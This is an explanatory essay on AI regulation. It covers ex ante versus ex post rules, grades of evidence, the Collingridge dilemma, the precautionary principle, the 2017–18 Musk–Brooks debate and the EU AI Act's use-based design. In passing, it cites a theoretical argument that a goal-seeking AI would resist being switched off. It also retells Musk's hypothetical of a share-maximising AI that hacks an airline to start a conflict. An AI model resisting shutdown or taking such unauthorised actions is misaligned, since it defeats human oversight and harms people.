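# Regulating demonstrated AI harms or future AI systems: what can regulation target?

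## What a regulation targets, and when it can act

AI regulation is the laws and official rules that govern how people develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it resembles older safety law, in which a legislature or a court changes what companies may do after someone gets hurt and investigators find the cause. But a good part of the demand for AI regulation concerns damage that has not happened, from systems that nobody has built yet. According to *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, a sizeable share of AI developers seem to think that what they are making could endanger humanity's survival.

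Suppose experts tell a government that an AI system two or three years away could help a small group shut down the country's power grid. The system hasn't been built and has caused no harm, so there is no product to recall. The government could still require companies to test new systems before release, tell officials what they are building, or pay for any damage that follows. It could also fund research and wait. These options differ in whom they bind and when they take effect, but public debate tends to reduce them to a choice between regulating "present harms" and regulating "speculative risks".

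### The parts of a rule

A rule specifies who must obey it, what fact triggers the duty, what the duty requires or forbids, and what consequence follows a breach. Road traffic law shows how freely these parts can be combined, because many countries address crash deaths at several different moments. One tool is type approval, under which a manufacturer must satisfy an authority that a car model meets safety standards before selling any cars of that design.

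| Rule | Who must obey | Trigger | Duty | After a breach | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | The would-be driver | Driving on public roads | Pass a test first | Fine or prosecution | Before the first drive |
| Type approval | The manufacturer | Selling a new car model | Show that the model meets the standards | No sales, or a recall | Before the first sale |
| Speed limit | The driver | Driving on a given stretch of road | Stay below the limit | Fine, or loss of licence | On every trip |
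| Liability | The driver, sometimes the manufacturer | A crash that injures someone | Have taken reasonable care | Compensation | After the crash |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks claims that a rule must apply to something that exists. That thing can be a person, a company or an activity, so a rule can cover technology that doesn't exist yet. A speed limit posted in 1970 still applies to someone driving a car that no engineer had thought of then, because it regulates drivers on a road, and both already existed. Rules about objects are harder to write in advance. Nobody in 1970 could have drafted a useful type-approval standard for self-driving software, because nobody knew what to measure.

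### Types of rule

An ex ante rule imposes a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as a test, a licence or a disclosure. An ex post rule attaches a consequence to harm, such as liability or a penalty. A speed limit is an ex ante rule, even though police enforce it while the car is moving, because a driver can break it without hurting anyone. The economist Steven Shavell draws the same distinction in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. He explains that authorities ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, while courts consider negligence only after harm has occurred. In his model, negligence therefore costs less to enforce, which lets courts examine each case more closely.

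*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Cheaper enforcement alone therefore does not settle the choice. In the power grid case, the developer probably knows its system better than any ministry does, which favours liability. But the second and third factors favour acting beforehand, because a national blackout could cost more than the developer owns and the victims might never connect the attack to a particular AI system.

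Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked whether liability after harm and safety regulation before it are substitutes or complements. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that they are mostly complements. In his model, the regulator knows too little about the risk, and injurers sometimes avoid a lawsuit or can't pay for the harm, so neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level and using both is generally better.

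Rules also differ in what triggers a duty. A use-based rule applies because of what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or driving, while a model-based rule applies because of a property of the model (the trained program at the core of the system), regardless of its use. That property is usually the amount of computation used in training, and the amount above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. But training computation is only a proxy for danger, and two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do.

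Regulation can target more than uses and models. Just Security lists four approaches to filling the gaps in existing law: extending data protection law, writing rules for particular sectors such as medical devices, passing one omnibus AI law, or regulating the computing hardware. Sector rules are the clearest example of regulating use. Hardware rules are about the furthest from it, and they are appealing because chips are physical objects that officials can inspect.

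Rules also differ in what they require. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by forbidding the release of a model that fails a safety test. A process rule governs how developers work, by requiring documentation, assessment, reporting or registration. Policymakers can write a process rule without knowing which harm will occur. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, calls transparency "a necessary precursor to effective regulation". In the dispute over California's AI safety bill SB 1047, some researchers supported process rules, arguing that they generate the evidence needed for later rules.

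Past formal attempts to make people study consequences in advance give some reason for caution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews two of them, technology assessment and environmental impact assessment. They rarely achieved their aim of informing collective decisions about risk, and shifted to easier questions or became largely procedural requirements, which a company can meet without changing what it builds.

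A legislature can also adopt a conditional rule, which imposes a duty only if a stated event occurs or a stated capability appears. For example, a law passed now could require any developer whose model later passes a specified hacking test to meet stricter security standards from that day on.

What a rule targets and when it acts are separate questions, and any target can be combined with any timing. A use-based law can require an employer to audit hiring software before using it, or to compensate a rejected applicant after the software discriminates. A model-based law can require a developer to test every model above a compute threshold before release, or to pay for whatever damage such a model later does. The principle "regulate uses, not models" therefore leaves the timing open. A rule that acts before harm occurs can still be based on past harm, as vehicle type approval is based on a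 century of crashes. A liability statute passed today can also cover a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen.

### Five grades of evidence

"Present or speculative" offers two boxes for evidence that comes in more kinds than that. A scale of five grades does better:

1. Harm observed. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and its logs show that the software failed to brake.
2. Harm observed but its cause disputed. Someone harms himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and his family and the company disagree about what part the chatbot played.
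3. Capability shown in tests. In a laboratory copy of a company network, a model breaks in without help.
4. Capability extrapolated from trends. Each new model completes longer hacking tasks than the last, and an analyst extends the line.
5. Harm argued from theory alone. A philosopher reasons that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards.

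"Demonstrated harm" here means damage that has occurred and that investigators have traced to an AI system. "Demonstrated capability" means an ability to cause harm that has appeared in a test before any real-world harm. A "speculative risk" is inferred from trends or theory, without an observed harm or a test result, and "speculative" is not meant as a criticism. Harm with a disputed cause fits none of these labels, which is one reason people argue about it so much.

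One event can supply both direct and calculated evidence of harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, about 35 people died of trauma and acute radiation soon after the Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986, and no one seriously doubts the cause. The article also gives a calculated projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths among the roughly five million people who received lower doses.

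The scale ranks kinds of evidence, not the size or probability of harms. The order in the middle is debatable, because a regulator may learn more from a careful test than from a messy record of real injuries. But a test doesn't establish that harm will occur, since a model that can break into a network in a laboratory may never be used by someone who wants it to do so and can get past its safeguards. It also matters who produces the evidence. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall the case of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken safe-exposure limit. The same concern applies to AI because companies run many of the tests on their own models.

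For risks in general, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a government's response could depend on the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and stronger evidence still might justify controls. This is sensible, but the size of the harm has to count too, because a government that looked only at the grade of evidence would treat a threat to the national grid and a threat to one office's printers alike. Sunstein himself says that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected toll is a single death.

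### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the drawbacks of waiting for better evidence comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, and is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is young enough to change easily, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

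His example was the car. In Croy's retelling in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), changing the design and use of cars in 1908 would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but change is hard. Britain did try to anticipate the dangers of cars, but a 1906 Royal Commission that Chesterman mentions took the main one to be the dust they threw up.

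Technologies become more expensive to control as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many. The organizations that use them also gain an interest in keeping them. Once hospitals, banks and software firms have built their work around a model, a regulator who wants it withdrawn has to deal with all of them, and each will have a reason to ask for a delay.

Societies have regulated technologies successfully, so the dilemma does not hold in its starkest form, which would make regulation hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as two conditions that vary from case to case. A new technology may cause harm through a familiar mechanism. Chemists, for example, can predict what a new engine's exhaust will do to the air without understanding the engine. Accidents in nuclear power and aviation are rare and complicated, so knowledge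 is poor, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of safety. Risk management works least well when the causal mechanism is newly identified, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond, or when the capability involved is broad and loosely defined.

General-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, may belong to all three of those hard groups. The grid example is a bit more hopeful because an attack on a grid is the same kind of harm whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and operators can strengthen their defences without knowing which model might be used.

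Many accounts of Collingridge's dilemma leave out the remedy he proposed, and some offer their own instead. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, for example, recommends "experimental governance", a programme of early and continuous collaboration, without mentioning Collingridge's remedy. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments.

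Collingridge thought that trying to forecast a new technology's effects was hopeless. Since people will make mistakes whatever they do, he argued, they should prefer decisions they can easily correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. He considered preferring such decisions equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He also advised watching the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate it, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money.

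A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, but a company that lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, can never get every copy back. These are very different decisions under Collingridge's test, even if the models are identical and nobody can say what harm either would do. The test also applies to statutes. A compute threshold that an agency can adjust, or a law that expires unless the legislature renews it, is easier to correct than a number fixed permanently in a statute.

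Croy has a good objection to keeping decisions correctable. Doing so costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the mistakes would be, which Collingridge had given up on predicting. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy also doubts that "keep your options open" means much, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and people want to keep the good ones. Sometimes the goal is urgent and the less flexible route is better.

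These points weaken the claim that forecasting is useless more than they weaken the advice. Croy proposes a modest revision, that prediction comes in degrees and that some of the options developers pursue should be easy to correct. A government with test results and trend lines is better placed to forecast than the carmakers of 1908 were, and it can use that evidence to judge how much to give up for reversibility.

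### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the most widely cited answer to how much proof a government should need before it acts, and it comes in a weak and a strong form. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of the weak form. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't specify which measure a government should adopt, and it doesn't apply to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

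The standard text of the strong form is the *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others whom the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped convene in the United States. The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. It does not require the harm to be serious or mention cost-effectiveness, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Sunstein accepts the weak form as close to a truism but rejects the strong form as paralysing. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a valuable framework for preventing harm.

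Sunstein reports four versions of the precautionary principle from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest holds only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second requires regulators to keep activities some margin below the level at which harm has appeared or seems likely. The third requires the best available protective technology unless supporters of the activity can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. The strictest bans the activity unless they can show this.

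Applied to AI, the strictest version would stop a developer from releasing a model without showing that it poses no appreciable risk. That may be impossible for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses, and the rule would work much like a ban. But Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. Requiring a developer to show that a model failed at a fixed list of dangerous tasks also puts the burden on the developer, but it is a burden the developer can meet.

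The precautionary principle also applies only under certain conditions. The European Commission adopted it in 2000, and according to Sunstein, the Commission's guidelines presuppose that someone has identified potentially negative effects and that a scientific evaluation was inconclusive or imprecise. A hacking ability that tests have shown, but whose danger experts dispute, would seem to meet these conditions. Whether a harm argued from theory alone meets them depends on whether an argument without data counts as a scientific evaluation.

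## Musk's call for early regulation and Brooks's answer, 2017–2018

In July 2017 Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before it did serious damage. Governors sign bills into law, and more than thirty attended. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported the same day that Musk wanted swift and decisive intervention. Musk had already told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014 that he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, according to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017).

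In a transcript of the session, The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, Musk says that regulation normally starts after several bad things have happened and the public protests. Many years later, the government sets up an agency despite opposition from companies. Musk thought society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because those products hurt some people without endangering everyone. But he considered AI a risk to civilisation itself, so he argued that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late".

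Musk also wanted a regulator because of competition between companies. A company that stops to check whether its AI is safe loses ground to rivals, and its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. A regulator could slow every company at once. This argument applies to any harm that a company can prevent only by moving more slowly than its competitors, even if the harm doesn't threaten civilisation.

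As evidence, Musk cited the pace of recent progress, such as the victory of AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, over the world's best player of the board game Go. He also told a story, which he stressed was hypothetical, about an AI ordered to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, hacks an airline's routing server, sends a plane over a war zone and anonymously reports an enemy aircraft overhead. In 2017 Musk had only extrapolation and theory to offer, which are the two weakest grades of evidence.

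Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, and he was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if someone announced the invention of a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would demand a ban, and nobody would have natural gas. He still didn't understand what kind of regulation Musk had in mind, beyond telling companies to slow down.

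Musk answered that the government had no insight into what AI companies were doing. He said it should set up an ordinary regulatory agency that would first find out, then write safety rules once it understood the situation. He gave Governor Hickenlooper of Colorado much the same advice, and three weeks later Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, described his position as more pragmatic than usual. Musk also dismissed the fear that companies would move to China, arguing that Boeing still builds aircraft in the United States despite heavy regulation.

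This is a decent answer to half of Ducey's question. Musk described how an agency could discover what to regulate, but not what rules would follow or what the agency would have to find before writing them. Earlier in the same session, he had wanted regulators to make companies pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to proceed. That is a much stronger proposal, and an agency still learning what AI companies do has no standard of safety to apply.

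### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to direct MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Two days after Musk's speech, he told the audience at a robotics event at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He added that people who issue warnings like Musk's don't work in AI themselves, whereas those who do "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level".

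In an interview with the technology site TechCrunch the same week, Brooks argued that a regulation adopted now is pointless unless it applies to something and changes something in the world. He challenged Musk to name the behaviour he wanted to change.

Brooks gave a fuller statement the next year in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews by the writer Martin Ford. Ford explains that interviewees could revise and expand the edited text before publication, so Brooks's words there are more considered than a remark at a conference. Ford first asked him about autonomous weapons. Brooks replied that lawmakers should decide what they don't want to happen and legislate against it, whatever technology people might use to do it. He said that many of the feared weapons could work without AI, and that AI might make some weapons less dangerous. For example, a frightened 19-year-old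 soldier can't risk letting the other side shoot first, but a robot can.

Ford later asked whether there would be a place for regulation once the big breakthroughs in AI had arrived. Brooks answered that regulation should cover what systems "are and are not allowed to do", not the underlying technology. He thought it would be crazy to stop research on optical computers just because they might speed up deep learning. But he thought it would be good to regulate whether self-driving delivery trucks may double-park in congested parts of San Francisco.

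Brooks's own example of a sensible regulation was a rule about double-parked robot trucks, at a time when there were hardly any such trucks. In the same TechCrunch interview, he predicted that it would be decades before large numbers of self-driving cars moved around ordinary cities. He didn't ask for evidence that the trucks had caused injuries, and could not have, because so few existed. People sometimes summarise his view as "regulate only existing, specific, demonstrably harmful tasks". "Specific" is fair and "existing" has some support in the interview, but "demonstrably harmful" goes beyond what he said.

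### The argument in steps

Brooks never set out his argument formally, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. A rule that changes nobody's behaviour is pointless.
2. To change behaviour, lawmakers have to specify which behaviour they want to change.
3. Nobody can specify the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet.
4. So rules written now for future AI systems are pointless.
5. People can do the same harmful thing with or without AI, and can use the same AI for good purposes.
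6. So rules should name acts, not technologies.

Steps 1 to 4 are about when to regulate, and steps 5 and 6 are about what to regulate. People who quote Brooks tend to treat the two as one conclusion, but someone can accept either without the other. The conclusion about what to regulate makes the one about timing harder to defend, because lawmakers can write a rule that names only an act, such as a speed limit, before anyone builds the machine.

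Brooks's support for step 3 is better than his critics usually admit. In a podcast interview, *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts 2018), he imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton understood optics better than anyone else of his time, but he wouldn't know the device's limits. He wouldn't guess that it needs recharging, and he couldn't rule out that it might turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who predict what superintelligent AI will do are in Newton's position.

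But Newton couldn't have told anyone that the phone was safe, either. Ignorance about a future system is equally a reason against writing detailed standards for it and against being confident that nothing will go wrong.

### Rules that came before the thing they regulate

Governments have several times adopted rules for things that nobody had yet built or used, and these cases test Brooks's premises fairly directly.

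In 1995 a group of states agreed a protocol to the United Nations convention on conventional weapons that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Engineers had built prototypes, but armies had not begun using such weapons in war. The protocol changes planning and buying, which happen years before any battle, because a government that has promised not to use a weapon has less reason to pay for it, and arms makers have fewer customers. It therefore had a purpose, although a strict reading of step 1 would make it pointless because soldiers weren't yet doing what it prohibited. Nobody can prove that armies would otherwise have used blinding lasers, and the same difficulty arises with any rule meant to prevent something that hasn't happened yet.

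The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set rules further in advance. States that join it may not put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, which covers weapons that nobody has invented. They also may not claim territory on the Moon, a rule agreed more than two years before anyone walked there. And they must authorise and supervise what private bodies do in space, a duty that applies to launches by SpaceX, founded 35 years later. Musk mentioned to the governors, without complaint, that the Federal Aviation Administration regulates his rockets.

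Brooks has a good reply to both cases, which is that the negotiators knew what they were banning. By 1995 doctors understood what a laser does to a retina, and by 1967 both superpowers had nuclear weapons and rockets that could lift them into orbit. The place or the device was new, but the act and its effect were familiar. Nobody in 2017 could describe a future AI takeover in comparable detail. The laser protocol is also consistent with his advice about good uses, because it lets armies use lasers for other legitimate purposes, including against optical equipment, even if someone is blinded by accident. It doesn't match his advice completely, since it bans only blinding by laser, not blinding in general.

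With this reply, the claim about targets still holds, but much of the claim about timing does not. If the treaties are acceptable because the negotiators could describe the act or the effect, then lawmakers must be able to describe what they regulate, but the system doesn't have to exist. They can easily describe the attack on a power grid, because engineers know what a blackout is and roughly how an attacker could cause one, even if no AI system can do it yet.

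Drug approval is a harder case for Brooks, because the authorities don't know a new drug's effects in advance. In the United States a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress wrote that law without knowing which drugs chemists would invent or what those drugs would do to patients. The law regulates the act of selling a drug and makes the seller investigate the drug's effects. So step 2 is too strong as it stands, because lawmakers can require someone else to investigate behaviour that they cannot specify.

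It is less clear how far the comparison with drugs applies to AI. Drug regulators know what to measure because the human body stays the same from one drug to the next, and because a company applies to sell a drug for a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no such stated purpose. Drug laws also followed a long history of poisonings, so Brooks could say they respond to demonstrated harm, even though each new drug must be approved before it has harmed anyone.

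Regulating what developers do today avoids most of these problems. AI companies already train models, test them and guard them against theft, so a law that makes them report their test results changes their behaviour from the day it takes effect. Musk's proposed agency would probably have needed a similar duty. Requiring companies to tell the government what they were building would also have answered Brooks's challenge to name the behaviour. Several disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026 take this approach. Brooks might object that a duty triggered by the size of a training run is a rule about technology, but his optical computer example concerns stopping research, and a laboratory can continue its research while reporting it.

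### Conditional rules

A conditional rule, such as stricter security for any developer whose model passes a hacking test, suits lawmakers who can describe a dangerous capability but don't know whether or when it will arrive. Until its model passes, a developer only has to run the test.

Such a rule requires nothing until its condition is met, but it passes Brooks's test of whether it "changes something" if it leads developers to prepare beforehand. A company that expects to reach the capability in two years would be wise to start working on security now. An early rule may also be easier to adopt. Musk complained that companies fight regulators for years, but a company has less to lose from a rule about a product it doesn't yet sell. This is a political reason for Collingridge's point that control is easiest early on.

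Such rules can go wrong in how their condition is tested. Someone has to measure the capability, and the test has to match the danger. If the test is too easy, harmless systems will meet the condition, and if it is badly designed, a dangerous system may not. Brooks's scepticism about prediction applies fully here, because the people who write the test are guessing what a dangerous system will look like.

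Musk himself warned the governors that regulations can outlive their purpose. He said they "are immortal" unless somebody goes and kills them, and gave the example of early laws that made someone walk ahead of each automobile with a lantern. A conditional rule that never takes effect does less damage than the lantern laws did, but someone still needs to review it, and an expiry date would help.

### What survives of Brooks's claim

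A rule must specify who has to comply and what they have to do. Musk's speech calling for AI regulation specified little of either beyond a first step of learning about AI. Detailed standards for the inner workings of a future system will probably be wrong, and rules that target acts or effects tend to last longer than rules that target machines.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, the city Brooks had chosen for his example. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, were programmed to request human confirmation at some dark signals. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked busy intersections. Lawmakers in 2018 would not have drafted a rule about queues of confirmation requests, but a rule against blocking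 intersections covers the case, and lawmakers could have applied one to driverless cars long before the first Waymo taxi carried a passenger.

Even a rule that targets the right act needs a person to hold responsible. Traffic law assumes a driver, and Brooks pointed out to Roberts that nobody had settled who is in charge of a driverless car. If a 12-year-old on the way to football practice tells the car to change its route, is the child driving? In Musk's story about the share portfolio, hacking an airline was already a crime in 2017, but that left open which human to hold responsible. A prosecution afterwards would also not have stopped the war.

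### Etzioni and others who wanted rules for applications

Other AI researchers sided with Brooks, although they disagreed about the details. Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, collected several replies in the days after the speech. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the most hostile: "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming." Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, called Musk alarmist but wanted governments to start regulating "the stupid AI we have today" at once, including biased algorithms, killer robots and the collection of medical data. Ford, who interviewed Brooks the following year, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years off. He opposed immediate restrictions, partly because the United States was competing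 with China.

Etzioni had softened his position by the time he published *Point: Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), which called regulation necessary to prevent harm. He suggested regulating AI applications in fields such as transport, medicine and politics, but leaving AI research alone. One of his reasons was that it would be hard to define what a law about "AI" covers, since AI once meant chess programs and now runs inside cars and medical devices. He preferred to work through existing regulators because he thought a single new AI agency would probably be unworkable.

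He offered five guidelines:

- Nobody should turn AI into weapons.
- An AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so "the AI did it" is no excuse.
- An AI system must disclose that it isn't human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from the source.
- It must not increase existing bias.

The second guideline is close to Brooks's position, and it makes someone responsible, which a rule about acts alone may not do. The first conflicts with Brooks, who thought that AI might make a weapon more restrained. The disclosure guideline applies to a system because it is AI, since a human who argues about politics online has no duty to announce that he is human. So even someone who wants to regulate applications ends up with some rules about the technology. Such rules are sensible where the harm depends on the technology, as when thousands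 of automated accounts pose as voters.

Etzioni didn't want governments to wait for harm, either. He expected new applications that no existing agency would cover, and wanted society to identify them "as early as possible" and assign each one to a regulator. That is hard to do with a general-purpose model. The European Union had the same difficulty with its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, which also set most duties by use.

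### Whether there would be time to react

Waiting for a system to exist is safe only if there is time to act between its arrival and its first serious harm. Brooks believed there would be. He told Roberts that nobody will wake up one day to an evil superintelligence, because the world will first have to deal with disdainful AI systems, then grumpy ones, then really nasty ones. "We won't let it go that way," he said. Walsh similarly expected researchers to have worked out the safeguards by the time machines became as smart as people, which most of the experts he had surveyed thought was at least 50 years away.

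The case for waiting depends heavily on this premise, which has two parts. Milder versions of a harm have to come first, and governments have to respond to them in time. Musk denied the second part when he described how slowly agencies appear after disasters. Whether the first part holds depends on how fast AI develops. Brooks's record on that question is unusually easy to check, because he published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since.

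| Forecast from 2018 | Brooks's date | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, but they use deep learning |
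| Human-level AI | About 2200, "just a guess" | Open |

Brooks's predictions about physical machines have held up very well. In 2018, Ford told him that others expected a driverless equivalent of Uber in about five years, and Brooks called that totally unrealistic. Five years later, General Motors suspended its driverless taxi service, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks could fairly mark several of his "no earlier than" dates as safe before they had arrived.

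His definitions do help his case somewhat. He doesn't count Waymo's cars as truly driverless, because remote staff advise them and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. These are real limits, and he explains them openly. But a city council dealing with the cars won't care much whether they meet his definition.

The definitions matter more for software. Brooks answers "no and yes" when asked whether he foresaw large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had predicted that something new would succeed deep learning from 2023 onwards, but he didn't know what it would be. When Ford asked him in 2018 what he meant by deep learning, he agreed that he meant many-layered neural networks trained by backpropagation. Large language models fit that description, so he was wrong that deep learning would be replaced, though he was right that something big would arrive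 and nearly exact about the year.

Brooks also underestimated what such software would be able to do. To show Roberts how little AI understood, he described a program that could label a photograph of children playing frisbee but could not say how big a frisbee is, or whether a six-month-old could play. Within a few years, ordinary chatbots could answer both questions. Brooks objects that language models give something that "sounds like an answer", and he has good examples, including a time when ChatGPT invented programming commands. But by January 2026 he was praising the rapid evolution of coding assistants. For a regulator, what a system can do, such as break into a power company's network, also matters more than whether it really understands what it is doing.

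One of Brooks's newer predictions seems at odds with the idea that regulation should ignore the technology. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), he wrote that developers would have to surround language models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", most of which nobody had yet invented. He added in the January 2026 scorecard that companies can't simply release the models as they come out of training. He was making an engineering point and didn't ask for a law, but he was describing a precaution that developers have to take with the model itself, before anyone puts it to a particular use.

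Brooks gave his general case for expecting slow change in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), which separates four stages. By his estimate, turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years, sometimes much longer, while generating hype takes very little time. He puts deploying a product at scale at twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping the economy at over fifty. He argues that people go wrong when they mistake the speed of one stage for the speed of another. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in every earlier case had also thought that this time was different, and that the reader simply wished to live at a special moment.

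The history is a reasonable starting point, but the reply is weak because a reader's wishes don't affect how fast software spreads. The figures also depend on which event Brooks uses as the endpoint. For Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991, he uses Microsoft's adoption of it in 2012 and counts about twenty years, although he notes that every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years.

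A bigger problem with using these time scales to decide when to regulate is that they measure how long a technology takes to reach most of its potential users. Some harms, such as mass unemployment or streets full of stalled taxis, depend on wide adoption, and for those Brooks's record is a good reason to expect some warning. But an attack on a power grid needs only one capable system and one person willing to use it, so it could happen soon after the first laboratory demonstration, before most businesses had bought the product.

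## Rules written for particular uses meet general-purpose models, 2021–2023

The European Union's AI Act is the largest trial so far of the idea that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed one set of rules for all member states. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It placed heavy obligations on a list of high-risk uses, required disclosure that some other systems were AI, and left the rest alone.

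The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called the draft AI Act "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". One of those choices, sorting systems by use, proved inadequate after OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later.

The Commission wrote in the memorandum that the law should intervene where there was a justified cause for concern, or where one "can reasonably be anticipated in the near future". So the draft regulated particular uses of AI without waiting for them to cause harm.

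### One high-risk use, from design to sale

Nearly everything in the draft depended on a system's "intended purpose". The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets the draft beside Italy's comments, defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts its name on it. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed outside safety checks, such as a medical device, or if its purpose appeared on a list covering eight areas of life.

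Hiring was on that list. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon scrapped an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the best-known evidence for the hiring rule was closer to a failed test than to a demonstrated harm.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applications. Under the draft it would first have to:

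- identify the known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remainder was acceptable;
- train and test the software on data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and check them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- tell customers how accurate the software is, and how it performs for the groups of people it will judge;
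- design it so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.

The company would then check its own compliance, attach the CE mark, and register the software in an EU database. After the sale, it would have to monitor the software and report serious incidents. If it changed the software's intended purpose, it would need a new assessment.

This scheme makes sense for a product with a single purpose, because the seller knows what the software is for and a test can show whether it does that job fairly. The Commission could add high-risk uses, taking into account whether a use had already caused harm and how easily people could reverse the outcome. The second factor is close to Collingridge's concern with mistakes that people can undo. But the Commission could add uses only within the eight areas, and only if the risk was at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

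### Why ChatGPT did not fit

General-purpose models already existed when the Commission published its draft. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a single model that could write essays, translate and produce code. By November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the member states had noticed that the draft did not address such models. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November, added a paragraph exempting general-purpose systems. The rationale was that such a system has no intended purpose, so selling one should trigger no duties.

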